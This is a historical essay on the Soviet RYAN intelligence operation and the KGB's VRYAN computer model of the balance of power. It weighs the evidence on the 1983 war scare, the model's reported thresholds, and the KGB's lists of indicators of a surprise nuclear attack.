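# Computer models that warn of a planned attack: the Soviet RYAN programme and AI systems that infer intent

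## Strategic warning and the Soviet fear of surprise attack

RYAN was a Soviet intelligence operation of the 1980s to look for signs that the United States and its NATO allies were preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The name abbreviates the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, led the operation, and its chairman, Yuri Andropov, explained the purpose in speeches to his officers in the spring of 1981. By then the KGB was already running a computer model that compared Soviet and American power, and it hoped the model would show when the gap had become dangerous.

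Popular accounts often claim that software nearly started a nuclear war in 1983. Specialists disagree about how much of that story is true. The main official case for taking the Soviet fear seriously is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (the PFIAB report), which the US government declassified in part in 2015. The board, which advises the president on intelligence, concluded that key Soviet leaders genuinely believed a sudden American attack was possible. The historian Simon Miles, who used East European archives for *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), is far more sceptical. He argues that RYAN was still a research project in late 1983, and that nobody in Moscow would have relied on its output to make a decision about war.

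### Warning before a launch and warning after it

Strategic warning is notice, days to months ahead, that an adversary is planning or preparing an attack. Tactical warning, usually from satellites or radar, is notice that an attack has begun, and it comes only minutes before the attack arrives. On 26 September 1983, sunlight on high clouds caused Soviet early-warning satellites to report five approaching American missiles. The satellites belonged to the Air Defence Forces, not the KGB. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to judge the report. He treated it as a false alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles.

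Strategic warning is a looser idea, and Grabo (2002), in *Anticipating Surprise*, concedes that the term has no single accepted definition. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on strategic warning for the US government for some thirty years, treats it as a judgment that an attack is probable, which analysts may reach long before they can name a day. In *Strategic Warning*, an article for the CIA's own journal, she objects to the official American definition of the time, which tied the term to attacks that "may be imminent". She argues that large troop movements and supply build-ups take weeks and are hard to hide, while the last steps, such as staff conferences and final orders, show few outward signs. In her example, Manchuria in 1945, Japanese intelligence watched Soviet forces gather for about seven months and correctly judged that they would be ready to attack at any time after 1 August, but had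 no immediate warning of the attack on the night of 8 August.

A nuclear strike with missiles that are already on standby needs even less visible movement than a land invasion, so anyone who wants days of notice must look for indirect signs. An indicator is an observable event, such as a blood drive or a change in communications, that analysts take as a sign of war preparations. Grabo distinguishes an indicator, which is a step the adversary might be expected to take, from an indication, which is information that the step is under way. A list of indicators is therefore a theory of how the adversary would go to war, and analysts can write one before they have any evidence.

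Analysts must also distinguish what an adversary can do from what it intends to do. They can count missiles and estimate their range, but satellite images don't show what leaders have decided. Jan Goldman, who edited Grabo's book, recalls that during the Cold War it was hard to count Soviet tanks, aircraft and ships, and harder still to determine what Soviet leaders intended.

According to the PFIAB report, the KGB analysts who judged American intentions assumed that the United States might be inclined to attack by surprise if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. That assumption is a large one, because it turns a measurement of strength into a forecast of behaviour.

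In July 1981 Andropov told Erich Mielke, the East German minister for state security, that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He thought they wanted enough superiority to force the Soviet Union into checkmate without a fight. "Maybe I am wrong," he added. The National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents, set this record beside the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador to the United States. Dobrynin recalled that, of the Soviet leaders he had served, probably only Andropov believed an attack could come at any moment. The East German record deserves more weight because it was made at the time, whereas Dobrynin's recollection dates from the 1990s, but both are consistent with Andropov being worried and unsure.

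### Minutes of notice, days of preparation

The PFIAB report estimates that before the early 1980s, Soviet radars could probably give about 13 minutes' notice of American land-based missiles and 5 to 15 minutes' notice of submarine missiles. Soviet engineers completed two long-range radars in 1981 and extended satellite coverage to all the American missile fields in 1983. Warning time rose to about 30 minutes for land-based missiles and a little over 15 minutes for submarine missiles aimed at Moscow.

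In late 1983 NATO began to deploy the Pershing II, an American ballistic missile, in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that it cut the warning time for a strike on Moscow to about 8 minutes. In January of that year, Andropov had told the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel that the flight would take close to six minutes. In October, Dmitri Ustinov, the Soviet defence minister, described the new missiles to his Warsaw Pact colleagues as means for a "decapitation strike", an attack that destroys a country's leadership before it can order a reply.

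The Soviet calculation assumed that the Pershing II had a range of 2,500 kilometres. The PFIAB report gives the actual range as 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites in West Germany. Washington had announced the lower figure, but Soviet specialists feared the higher one, and their fear matters more than the true range in explaining Soviet behaviour. Even so, the Pershing II explains only part of that behaviour. By the board's figures, submarine missiles could have struck with as little as 5 minutes' notice a few years earlier, so the Pershing II revived an earlier danger. It also arrived more than two years after Andropov's speeches. In 1981 its deployment was still a plan, which NATO had adopted in December 1979.

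Short notice mattered more because so few people could act on it. According to the PFIAB report, probably no more than three political leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Under severe time pressure the number fell to two, the general secretary of the Communist Party and the defence minister, and in the extreme case the general secretary alone could order a launch. These men would have had at most about ten minutes to confer, agree and issue orders, possibly while moving to an underground command post. Eight minutes' notice would have given them even less time. Only they could release the codes that unlocked the missiles, and the board found no evidence that they had delegated this power to the generals.

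The Soviet leaders were also old and ill. Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, his successor Andropov in February 1984, and Konstantin Chernenko in March 1985. Andropov spent part of his term governing from a hospital bed. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, seemed to ask publicly three times whether such leaders could meet their responsibilities in a crisis. The board thinks he may have wanted his own staff to have some authority to launch.

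Many of the weapons needed more time than the leaders did. About 95 per cent of the missiles in silos could launch within several minutes, but no bombers stood on runway alert, and only 15 to 18 per cent of the ballistic missile submarines were normally on patrol or on the way there. The rest of the force needed hours or days. Soviet planners had long accepted this because they expected a nuclear war to grow out of a political crisis and then a conventional war, so the crisis would give them time to prepare. If an attack came without a crisis, only strategic warning could give them days of notice, and better radar could not replace it.

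In February 1983, KGB headquarters told its residencies, the KGB stations abroad, that at least a week would pass between a preliminary NATO decision to attack and the strike itself. But eight months later Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm, told his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, that the other side could now use strategic weapons in less than 24 hours, and that the work was therefore about "the phase of decision-making". He wanted to detect a decision to attack before most of its physical consequences had appeared.

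### The memory of 1941 and the case for striking first

Soviet leaders had lived through Germany's surprise invasion in June 1941. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997), a monograph for the CIA's historical centre, calls it the worst military disaster in Russian history. Stalin had received detailed and timely reports of the coming invasion but explained them away. Fischer suggests that Stalin's successors concluded that it was safer to assume the worst, and that this led to RYAN. This is an inference about motive, but Miles, who disagrees with much of the war-scare story, also puts the memory of 1941 at the centre of Soviet thinking. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who later replaced Ogarkov, summed up Soviet doctrine to Dobrynin as "1941 shall not be repeated."

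The German invasion of 1941 was a weak argument for a new collection programme, because Stalin already had warnings of the attack. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, by Borer, Twining and Burkett, argues that US intelligence likewise gave clear warning of the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and that presidents who were pursuing other policies did not recognise it. Collecting more reports does not make a leader believe them. It also does not correct a readiness to believe the worst, which was the more likely fault in Moscow in 1981.

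Under Soviet doctrine, early warning could also be used for pre-emption, which means striking first because one believes the other side is about to strike. Soviet military writers held that the side that launched massed nuclear strikes first would have an overwhelming advantage, and Soviet exercises regularly showed Soviet forces striking just before a NATO nuclear attack. General Valentin Varennikov of the General Staff recalled that a 1983 exercise, Zapad 83, began with reliable data that the enemy's leaders had decided on a surprise attack, and that Soviet forces then attacked to disrupt it. Such a plan depends on knowing that the enemy has decided to attack, and tactical warning comes too late for that. In public, meanwhile, the Soviet Union had promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

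It is less clear how closely RYAN served this doctrine. In its instructions of February 1983, the KGB explained that discovering a planned attack earlier would leave more time for "retaliatory measures". Editors at the National Security Archive interpret this phrase as a pre-emptive strike. It could equally include sending submarines to sea and moving leaders to shelter, which Soviet forces badly needed time to do. Either way, the doctrine made a mistaken warning dangerous. The PFIAB report says that in a tense period, a strong misperception could cause a strong and ill-founded reaction.

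### The founding of RYAN

The first signs of the new priority date from before Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981. In October 1980 a paper for the head of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, described a nuclear directive by President Jimmy Carter as preparation for a sudden pre-emptive strike. Late that year Kryuchkov reportedly told a closed audience that the party had instructed its intelligence services not to overlook the possibility of an American missile attack. Both items come from the PFIAB report, which is based on secret sources.

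Researchers found Soviet texts from the following spring in the Ukrainian KGB archive. On 25 March 1981 Andropov told KGB officers that foreign intelligence must not miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. He repeated the order on 25 May at a KGB conference, which Brezhnev attended, and called it the service's main objective. He also asked for concrete details of what the enemy was doing, since a general picture of its military preparations was no longer enough.

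The best-known account of the May conference comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, and the historian Christopher Andrew. They write that Andropov declared that the United States was actively preparing a surprise attack and announced that the KGB and the GRU would search for the signs together, under the name RYAN. The National Security Archive points out that the text of the speech contains neither the name nor any explicit reference to joint work with the GRU, though the Archive's editors think that other East European papers largely support Gordievsky's account. The conference, its date and the order to watch for a nuclear strike are therefore documented, but the claim that Andropov launched a named joint operation that day rests on testimony.

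It is even less certain when any part of the programme began operating. Gordievsky said that residencies received their first RYAN requirements in November 1981. According to the PFIAB report, Andropov set that month as a deadline, over protests from the staff who had to meet it. Miles suggests that the official start may have been a meeting of Warsaw Pact intelligence chiefs in May 1982, and notes that some posts abroad received their instructions only in February 1983.

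No document explains why the Soviet leadership gave the order when it did. Fischer suggests that the trigger was a series of secret probes that American aircraft and warships began near Soviet borders in mid-February 1981. The timing fits Andropov's speeches, but if the report of Kryuchkov's words in late 1980 is right, he spoke before the probes began, so they can at most have strengthened an existing worry.

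### A model and a search

The KGB's VRYAN model and its RYAN programme were separate, though later accounts often merge them. VRYAN was a computer program that estimated the correlation of forces, the Soviet term for the overall balance of military, economic and political power, and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. KGB specialists developed it in the mid-1970s and had it running by 1979. In RYAN, officers at the residencies watched for indicators and reported to Moscow. The model measured capability, from which the KGB inferred intent using its premise about superiority, while RYAN's officers looked for intent directly in what Western governments did. Fischer distinguishes the computer-aided estimate in early 1981 that the Soviet Union was losing ground from the intelligence alert that followed in May.

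The confusion is understandable because some Soviet documents and former KGB officers call the search VRYAN, and the PFIAB report uses that name for both the search and the computer model. The extra letter stands for the Russian word for "surprise". RYAN also had a computer side. The East German files that Miles cites describe plans for a system that would sort a mass of incoming reports fast enough to detect an attack, which is a different task from comparing the strength of two countries.

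The evidence for the search is also stronger than the evidence for the model. It includes speeches, KGB instructions and East German files. Most of the detail about the model comes from a few pages of the PFIAB report, whose sources remain secret.

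## The computer model that scored the balance of power

Military and economic specialists reportedly built the VRYAN model for the KGB. Its main purpose, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, was to identify unstable situations in which a decline in Soviet power might tempt the United States to strike first. KGB officers also wanted help judging the balance of power between the two countries, which they found harder as Western technology advanced and relations with the United States grew more complicated. In the late 1970s they reportedly told the Politburo, the committee of party leaders that governed the Soviet Union, that they could not assess the balance without such a model. The Politburo approved. Since the specialists had begun work in the mid-1970s, it was probably approving the model's use rather than its creation.

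The correlation of forces, which the KGB wanted to measure, was already central to Soviet thinking. Fischer quotes the political scientist Vernon Aspaturian, who distinguished it from the Western idea of a balance of power. Governments can create a balance of power by deliberate policy, but Soviet writers understood the correlation of forces as the product of social and historical processes that policy could change only at the margins. In the 1970s Marxist theorists were convinced that it had a scientific basis and that history had settled it in the Soviet Union's favour. By this theory, a falling score was worse news than a shortage of missiles, because a government could build more missiles but could do little to change the direction of history.

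### From 40,000 entries to one percentage

The model used a database of 40,000 elements, each with a weight that set how much it counted towards the total. The board had heard that the elements came from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War, but it did not know what the elements were. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, with help from prominent economists and military experts elsewhere in the government. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet state budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The board did not explain where the KGB found equally detailed figures for the United States, although errors in those figures would distort the result just as much.

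A mainframe of the 1970s could easily multiply 40,000 numbers by their weights and add them up. The model may have done more than that, since the board describes its core as complex software that continually re-evaluated the data. Even so, the hard part was deciding what to count and how much weight to give it, and people had to do both before the computer could calculate a score.

The final percentage compared Soviet power with the combined economic, military and political power of the United States, which the KGB fixed at 100. Its experts believed that the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60 and that 70 would give a desirable margin. They considered 40 the critical threshold, below which the country would be dangerously inferior. These thresholds were the experts' opinions, and nothing in the board's account suggests that they derived them from past cases in which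 a stronger country had or had not attacked a weaker one.

KGB staff could run the calculation at any time, and reports based on it reportedly went to the Politburo once a month. At first some officers were optimistic that technical progress would gradually improve the Soviet position, but by 1984 the score was 45. That is the only score the board gives. Without an earlier one, nobody can tell whether the score had fallen steadily since 1979 or had been low from the start. The KGB may also have changed the weights over time. Fischer offers one earlier piece of evidence, the KGB's gloomy computer-aided estimate of early 1981, but his source is a 1995 *Washington Times* article by William T. Lee.

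### An invented example of the scoring

The real weights are unknown, but a much smaller model shows how much they matter. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the score has only three parts, and that for each part an analyst divides Soviet strength by American strength. The Soviet Union has 0.9 of American military strength, 0.4 of American economic strength and 0.3 of American technological strength. The analyst multiplies each ratio by its weight, adds the results and multiplies by 100:

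score = 100 × (military weight × 0.9 + economic weight × 0.4 + technology weight × 0.3)

The weights must add up to 1. An analyst who thinks armed forces matter most might choose the first set of weights below, and one who thinks technology will decide the contest might choose the second.

| Part | Soviet-to-US ratio | First weights | Points | Second weights | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45 | 0.2 | 18 |
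| Economy | 0.4 | 0.3 | 12 | 0.3 | 12 |
| Technology | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Score | | | 63 | | 45 |

Both analysts used the same facts about the two countries on the same day, but on the KGB's scale the first would report that the Soviet Union was safe and the second that it was five points from the critical threshold.

The choice of what to count affected judgments in Washington too. *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations*, Fischer's formerly secret article for the CIA, describes a Reagan administration worried about its own weakness. It was expanding its forces to close a "window of vulnerability", which it believed had opened when the United States lost its lead in nuclear delivery systems. In a joint assessment dated 14 November 1983 and published by the National Security Archive (2013), the Defense Department and the CIA judged the nuclear balance "probably adequate" to deter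 a direct attack on the United States. A Soviet score of 45 is consistent with both views, because the Americans were mostly comparing weapons, in which the two sides were close, while the KGB also counted economic strength, in which the gap was wider. The two agencies also conceded that their analysts had paid little attention to the factors that mattered most to the Soviets, and had implicitly assumed that Soviet assessments resembled their own.

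The example also shows how the score can fall even when the Soviet Union loses no strength. If Soviet strength stays constant and American strength grows by 3 per cent a year in all three fields, every ratio shrinks in the same proportion, so the analyst can divide the score by 1.03 each year. The first analyst's 63 drops to about 54 after five years and falls below 40 in the sixteenth year. The second analyst's 45 falls below 40 at the end of the fourth. If both sides grew but the Americans grew faster, the scores would still fall, but more slowly.

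Because the KGB fixed American power at 100, any American growth appeared on its scale as Soviet decline. If Soviet power stayed the same, a fall in the Soviet score from 60 to 45 meant that American power had grown by a third. Whether that growth came from new missiles or a boom in office computers affected the score only through the weights. The Soviet score would therefore be expected to fall steadily if the United States were simply richer and more inventive, with no plan to attack.

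### The step from strength to intention

The KGB treated a low score as a warning only because it assumed that a superior United States might attack. This assumption had wide support at headquarters. According to the PFIAB report, many senior specialists on the United States and on military affairs had serious reservations about some of Andropov's views, but reportedly agreed with him on this. Many also thought that events were moving in that direction. A group of technocrats who advised Andropov had persuaded him that the Soviet Union would keep falling behind in economic power and scientific expertise.

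No amount of data in the model could test this premise, because the analysts had assumed it before they ran the program. The years from 1945 to 1949 provide a partial test, because the United States was then the only country with nuclear weapons and did not use them against the Soviet Union. That is only one case, and a Soviet analyst could have answered that the early American arsenal was small. But it is evidence of how the United States acts when it is superior, and the database, as the board describes it, contained no such evidence. The premise also overlooks a point suggested by Andropov's remark to Mielke about checkmate, that a country has less reason to fight if superiority gets it what it wants.

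A ratio of total power also leaves out retaliation. The main deterrent to a nuclear attack is the damage the victim could still do afterwards. That damage depends on how many of the victim's weapons would survive and reach their targets, and hardly at all on the size of the attacker's economy. In the invented example, American economic growth lowers the Soviet score every year, although the Soviet missiles remain as dangerous as before.

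The board conflated these two measures. It reported that American intelligence had built computer simulations "approximating the VRYAN model". In these simulations, a surprise American attack left Soviet forces able to deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. The board believed that VRYAN would have shown the same thing. But it had just explained that it did not know VRYAN's data elements, and the score it had described measured national power, not which missiles would survive a first strike. A quarter of 6,100 is about 1,500 warheads, which may have been too few for the Soviet General Staff's target list but would still have devastated the United States. The simulations are useful evidence that Soviet forces were vulnerable to surprise, but we can learn little about VRYAN from them.

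The reported inputs raise a similar doubt. Labour, raw materials and industrial capacity helped decide the Second World War because it lasted for years and factories kept replacing what the armies lost. A nuclear exchange might be over in hours. If the board's information about the inputs was right, much of the score measured how well each country could sustain a long war, which was not the kind of war the KGB was trying to predict.

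### The reported attack below 40

According to the board's account, if the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks. If this is true, an inaccurate score could have led to war. In the declassified copy of the PFIAB report, the statements about the warning and the attack both follow blanks where censors removed text. The missing words may have identified the source or shown how far the board trusted it. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether the claim describes an agreed policy or one officer's opinion of what would happen.

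Later on the same page, the board says it found no sign that the model was connected to military operational plans, and no evidence that the Politburo ever drew up contingency plans based on its results. A government that intended to launch a nuclear strike within weeks of a particular score would probably have made plans for it. But the board's next sentence begins with "Nevertheless", and the censors removed what follows, so the board may have had information that pointed the other way.

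The executive summary of the same report describes the model less carefully, as a program to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a pre-emptive Soviet attack "might be justified". In the body of the report, the model warns that the United States might be tempted to attack. A 1988 American intelligence estimate, which the board also cites, describes the VRYAN programme as an effort to warn of decisive American military superiority. These purposes overlap, but only the summary's version, which has the weakest evidence of the three, makes the model a tool for deciding on a Soviet first strike.

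The claim also does not easily fit the usual meaning of pre-emption, which requires a belief that the other side is about to strike. A score of 39 does not show what American commanders are doing that week. Attacking because one expects to be weaker later is normally called preventive war, and a few reports describe Soviet officials talking about it. The board mentions one report that many officials in Andropov's time were discussing a desperate first strike to "level the playing field". Fischer cites the memoirs of Gyula Horn, the last communist foreign minister of Hungary, who recalled Soviet marshals openly arguing, after some vodka, for attacking the West before it gained superiority in every field. Fischer calls this anecdotal, and neither report mentions a computer or a threshold.

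The nearest thing to a plan is a secret document that Brezhnev had the Warsaw Pact leaders sign in the Crimea in August 1981. It authorised Moscow to send the alliance's forces to war without first consulting the other members. According to the board, it discussed likely Soviet responses to changes in the correlation of forces, and one of its scenarios was the pre-emption of an attempted American surprise attack. The document shows that Soviet planners thought about the overall balance and about striking first in the same context. But in that scenario the Soviet Union acts because an American attack is under way or in preparation. This is the older doctrine of pre-emption, which requires evidence of such an attack, and a score could not supply that evidence.

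### Other traces of a Soviet model

There is little evidence about the model from outside the PFIAB report. The National Security Archive's *Soviet Side 1983 War Scare* (2018) describes the shortage of Soviet sources other than Gordievsky's material as a key problem in studying the war scare, and sources on the model are even scarcer than sources on the search. Gordievsky appears to have mentioned a model, but his account reached the public indirectly. In May 1990 the journalist Don Oberdorfer interviewed a former official who summarised the PFIAB report, which was still secret. The National Security Archive later published Oberdorfer's notes. In them, Gordievsky is the source for a "large computer model" in the Soviet Defence Ministry that gave numbers and relative weights to military, economic and psychological factors.

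This account comes from a summary of the same report, so it is not independent confirmation. It also differs from the board's text, which places the model in the KGB and does not mention psychological factors. Oberdorfer's informant may have muddled the details, or Gordievsky may have heard of a different system. Gordievsky may also have been one of the unnamed sources for the board's pages on VRYAN, though the redactions make this impossible to check. If he was, much of what is known about the model may come from one man, who worked in London and not at the institute that ran it.

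The Archive also points to the article "In Pursuit of the Essence of War", which American intelligence officials circulated on 23 November 1983. It describes a Soviet method that had "cataloged and computerized" the correlation of forces and produced highly objective results. The Archive suggests that this may refer to the computer Gordievsky described. But the officials had attached the article to a memorandum on how the Soviet military used historical data to analyse operations, so it could equally refer to how Soviet staff officers calculated the odds in a battle.

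The Soviet military had models of its own. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a Pentagon-funded collection of interviews, includes several with Vitalii Tsygichko, a former colonel who ran a department modelling European war at a military research institute from 1967 to 1977. In December 1990 he told Hines that the General Staff's main operations directorate assessed the correlation of forces both worldwide and by region, and that these assessments directly supported decisions on deployments and readiness. Gordievsky's Defence Ministry model may have been similar, but this is conjecture, because Tsygichko was describing the directorate in 1990 and did not say that it used a single score. If he was right, Soviet forces had numbers that were much more closely tied to their operational decisions than the KGB's monthly percentage was.

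East German files contain more about Soviet computing in general than about VRYAN. In an essay in Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of these files with commentary, Nate Jones says that the East Germans were sceptical of Soviet computing. He credits Markus Wolf with a snide remark that Soviet computer projects were in danger of never getting off the ground. But in the document itself, Wolf (1984), *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, the remark comes from Lev Shapkin, a KGB general who was deputy head of foreign intelligence. After Wolf's officers showed him their own computer applications, Shapkin warned them that, in Soviet experience, such projects could fail unless the designers first solved the underlying logic, software and compatibility. A KGB general's warning is better evidence of Soviet difficulties than an ally's jibe would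 have been. In the passage of his memoirs that Jones quotes, Wolf expresses doubts about the Soviet obsession with a nuclear attack but does not mention computers.

Shapkin was advising on East German projects, and the wider talks concerned the RYAN search. In the same collection, Fischer writes that the KGB and the East Germans apparently never gave their warning signs numerical weights and never solved their software problems. The model reportedly had 40,000 weighted elements and had been running for five years, so the problems with the search are weak evidence against the model. Wolf's note of the meeting covers staffing, shifts and communications but does not mention a percentage score or a critical threshold, although the score had reached 45 by that year, according to the board. The KGB may have preferred not to tell an ally how weak it thought the Soviet Union had become.

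### Whether the leaders trusted the number

The board said it could not tell how far VRYAN was driving Politburo thinking. Almost all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that a model that claimed to be scientific and put a confusing balance into numbers would have appealed to them. This guess is reasonable, and it fits the story that the Politburo approved the model when the KGB said it could not manage without one. But the board cites no leader who praised the model or quoted its results, and the KGB had an interest in telling the Politburo that only its computer could do the job.

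Tsygichko's experience suggests that senior officials did not accept a result just because a computer had produced it. In 1972 and 1973 his institute modelled a Soviet nuclear strike on every NATO airfield and found that prevailing winds would carry severe contamination back over Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union. The General Staff checked the model for another six months and confirmed the finding. Tsygichko told Hines and colleagues that Marshal Viktor Kulikov, then chief of the General Staff, ordered him to change the conclusions or retire. He refused and kept his post, but his superiors classified the work so highly that almost nobody saw it. Exercise maps still showed neat patches of contamination that troops could drive around. Tsygichko believed that Kulikov and his generals knew the results were right and rejected them because they threatened military doctrine and spending.

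This is one man's account of a quarrel he took part in, and it concerns generals in the early 1970s, not the Politburo a decade later. It suggests that the board's guess may depend on whether a model's results suit the people who receive them. Tsygichko's model predicted that the generals' plans would ruin their own side, and they suppressed it. VRYAN's results matched what Andropov already believed and justified more work for the KGB, so the KGB's leaders had little reason to challenge them.

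Other Soviet leaders could have reached the same gloomy view without a model. Fischer argues that President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space, announced in March 1983, reinforced the trend the computer had predicted. As evidence of the mood, he quotes a private conversation between Marshal Ogarkov and an American journalist. Ogarkov said the Soviet Union could not match the quality of American weapons for a generation or two, because modern military power depended on computers. American children played with them, he said, while the Soviet Defence Ministry did not have one in every office. A man who thought this would have found a score of 45 easy to believe and learned very little from it. If any of the monthly reports to the Politburo survive with their readers' notes, they might show whether anyone ever changed their mind because of the score.

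## The list of signs and the officers who had to report them

For RYAN, KGB officers in foreign capitals looked for signs of war preparations and reported them to Moscow. Headquarters raised its demands in steps. In January 1982 it told the residencies on alert to make RYAN a high priority in their work plans for the year. In March it sent the senior officer who coordinated the requirements to Washington to oversee collection there. On 17 February 1983 it told the residencies that the task had "acquired an especial degree of urgency". This account comes from Fischer, who relies largely on documents and testimony from Gordievsky.

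### The February 1983 telegram

The London copy of the February telegram went to Arkadi Guk, the head of the residency, under his alias Yermakov. Gordievsky worked for Guk. According to CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky the Greatest Spy You've Never Heard Of*, he carried the telegram out of the embassy in his pocket and handed it to his British contact.

Headquarters wanted a continual watch for any sign that Western governments had decided to use nuclear weapons or were preparing to. Guk had to involve his whole operational staff, redirect existing agents who might know something, recruit new ones and put selected targets under surveillance. The residency had to send a report every two weeks, even if it had nothing to report.

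The telegram came with a list of seven "immediate" and thirteen "prospective" tasks, which Jones (2013) summarises in *The 1983 War Scare*. Officers had to find out where people might shelter or go in an evacuation, and how much blood the blood banks held. They had to watch the people who would make a nuclear decision, the buildings where they would make it and the depots where the weapons were stored. They also had to keep track of communications lines, the security services, and the heads of churches and banks. Jones thinks many of these observations would have been very poor indicators. Others, above all those at the missile depots, might have revealed a real attack.

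The KGB also enclosed a briefing on how the United States or NATO would start a nuclear war, including the five levels of American military readiness. Jones calls it thorough and accurate. Headquarters knew less about British life. It told residencies to look for increases in blood purchases and in the price paid for blood, but British donors are unpaid and donation campaigns are regular events, according to E-International Relations' *Did Oleg Gordievsky's Espionage Hasten the End of the Cold War?* The essay also objects that defence officials sometimes work late for ordinary reasons, and that a clergyman's opinions about nuclear war do not reflect government policy.

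Gordievsky and Andrew published a photograph of only the first page of the telegram. The remaining pages, which contain most of the detail, are available only in their English translation. Jones compares the telegram with the KGB's annual reports for 1981 and 1982, which describe stronger intelligence work against a sudden outbreak of war, and with Bulgarian instructions from 1984, which show an allied service looking for similar signs. These papers confirm the programme's purpose but not the London tasks. A list that the KGB gave to East Germany in 1984 is a better check, because it includes many of the same signs, among them blood drives and the movement of bank assets, and did not come through Gordievsky.

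### The catalogue of indicators

That list, the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), covers five areas: politics, the military, the intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Within each area it lists broad tasks, then main measures, then "special indicators". In politics, one task was to detect a decision to attack. A main measure under that task was an extraordinary meeting of the National Security Council, the president's senior advisers on foreign and military policy. An officer who could not learn of such a meeting could still look for former presidents arriving in Washington or an unusual number of official cars parked at the White House.

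The table shows how many numbered measures and special indicators each area has. It also shows a sign that has few peaceful explanations next to one that has many.

| Area | Entries | Few peaceful explanations | Many peaceful explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 69 | A request to use nuclear weapons reaches NATO headquarters | Leaders cancel trips and speeches |
| Military | 70 | Crews load nuclear bombs onto aircraft that are not normally on alert | Commanders restrict soldiers' leave |
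| Intelligence services | 57 | Western embassies in the Soviet Union suddenly destroy masses of documents | A Western government expels Soviet officials |
| Civil defence | 35 | Authorities start to evacuate civilians from endangered areas | The largest museums close for repairs |
| Economy | 23 | Airlines hand their aircraft to allied air forces | Companies fill their warehouses with fuel and raw materials |

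These entries add up to about 250. The figure of 292 indicators, which Schaefer and colleagues apply to the KGB catalogue, comes from a 1986 East German report. It probably refers to the East Germans' own version, which they had promised to align with the Soviet one.

Officers could recognise many of the signs only if they knew what was normal. The KGB asked them to report more cars "than usual", for example, or ministers arriving at unusual times. An officer in London who began counting lit windows in February 1983 had no continuous record of the normal situation to compare the counts with. The *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986), by the Stasi, the East German security ministry, states that unusual events could be judged only against such a record. It gives this as one reason for setting up a permanently staffed situation room.

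The East Germans also proposed additions to the list, several of which treated opposite changes as signs of a planned attack. Both a fall and a rise in travel between West Germany and West Berlin would count, as would both the strengthening and the running down of Western spy networks. Another proposed sign was an effort by Western intelligence services to keep to their usual routine when other changes suggested that they should be busier.

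In his essay for Schaefer and colleagues, Jones argues that the full list makes the programme look more rational and effective than Gordievsky's shorter version did. For example, RYAN observers had identified two specially equipped aircraft from which an American president could govern during a nuclear war. Jones also notes that American intelligence was compiling its own list of Warsaw Pact indicators by 1985. He adds that, according to US Army training materials, an observer might have predicted the attack on Iraq in January 1991 from the number of pizzas delivered to the Pentagon. This supports the Soviet interest in officials who work late. But a Soviet officer who counted the pizzas would have learned only that the Pentagon was busy, and could easily have been wrong about whom it planned to attack.

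### Why the services relied on visible signs

Fischer, in the collection by Schaefer and colleagues, attributes the long list to the fact that neither the KGB nor the East Germans had agents with access to an American decision to launch. They wanted what he calls "message-like" intelligence, which comes from agents who can see plans and decisions, but had to settle for "observable" intelligence, which consists of things that people can see and count.

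In the August 1984 talks that Wolf recorded, Shapkin stressed the need to obtain the adversary's documents on preparations for a surprise attack. Officers were to use the list of signs when they could not get those documents. Two years later, the Stasi still described agents in the enemy's decision-making centres as the main method and external signs as a supplement.

The two services had well-placed agents at NATO headquarters, and the catalogue shows more inside knowledge of NATO than of the White House. For NATO, the KGB named a type of urgent message, "Whisky", that senior commanders would send to request permission to use nuclear weapons. For the White House, it suggested watching for police on neighbouring roofs and for fewer meetings with journalists. The KGB assumed that Washington would consult its allies before an attack. Its NATO sources might have noticed such consultations, but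 they would have had little to see if the president had consulted nobody in Europe.

Good sources did not always reassure the people who read their reports. Fischer points out that the agents at NATO had revealed a crisis-management system designed to warn of a Warsaw Pact attack. This was evidence that NATO feared being attacked, but the KGB and the East Germans decided that NATO could also use the system to prepare an attack of its own.

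In April 1986 the Stasi reported that it covered 226 of the 292 indicators, or 77 per cent, "though to varying degree". Fischer finds the claim unclear, since it might mean that officers had seen these signs or that they had looked and found nothing. The surrounding text suggests that the ministry simply had some way of monitoring them. But it also shows that coverage was weakest for the leaders who would decide on an attack and the crews who would launch it. East German officers wrote that they needed to do more to cover the political and military leadership, and that they had no reliable means of monitoring American strategic nuclear forces.

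Shapkin told the East Germans that about a third of American nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a decision to attack would not necessarily set off all the measures on the list. He therefore wanted to include only those that were indispensable to a surprise attack. The KGB's list of about 250 entries hardly met that standard. A government can fire missiles without first closing its museums or collecting blood, and either step could give away a surprise attack.

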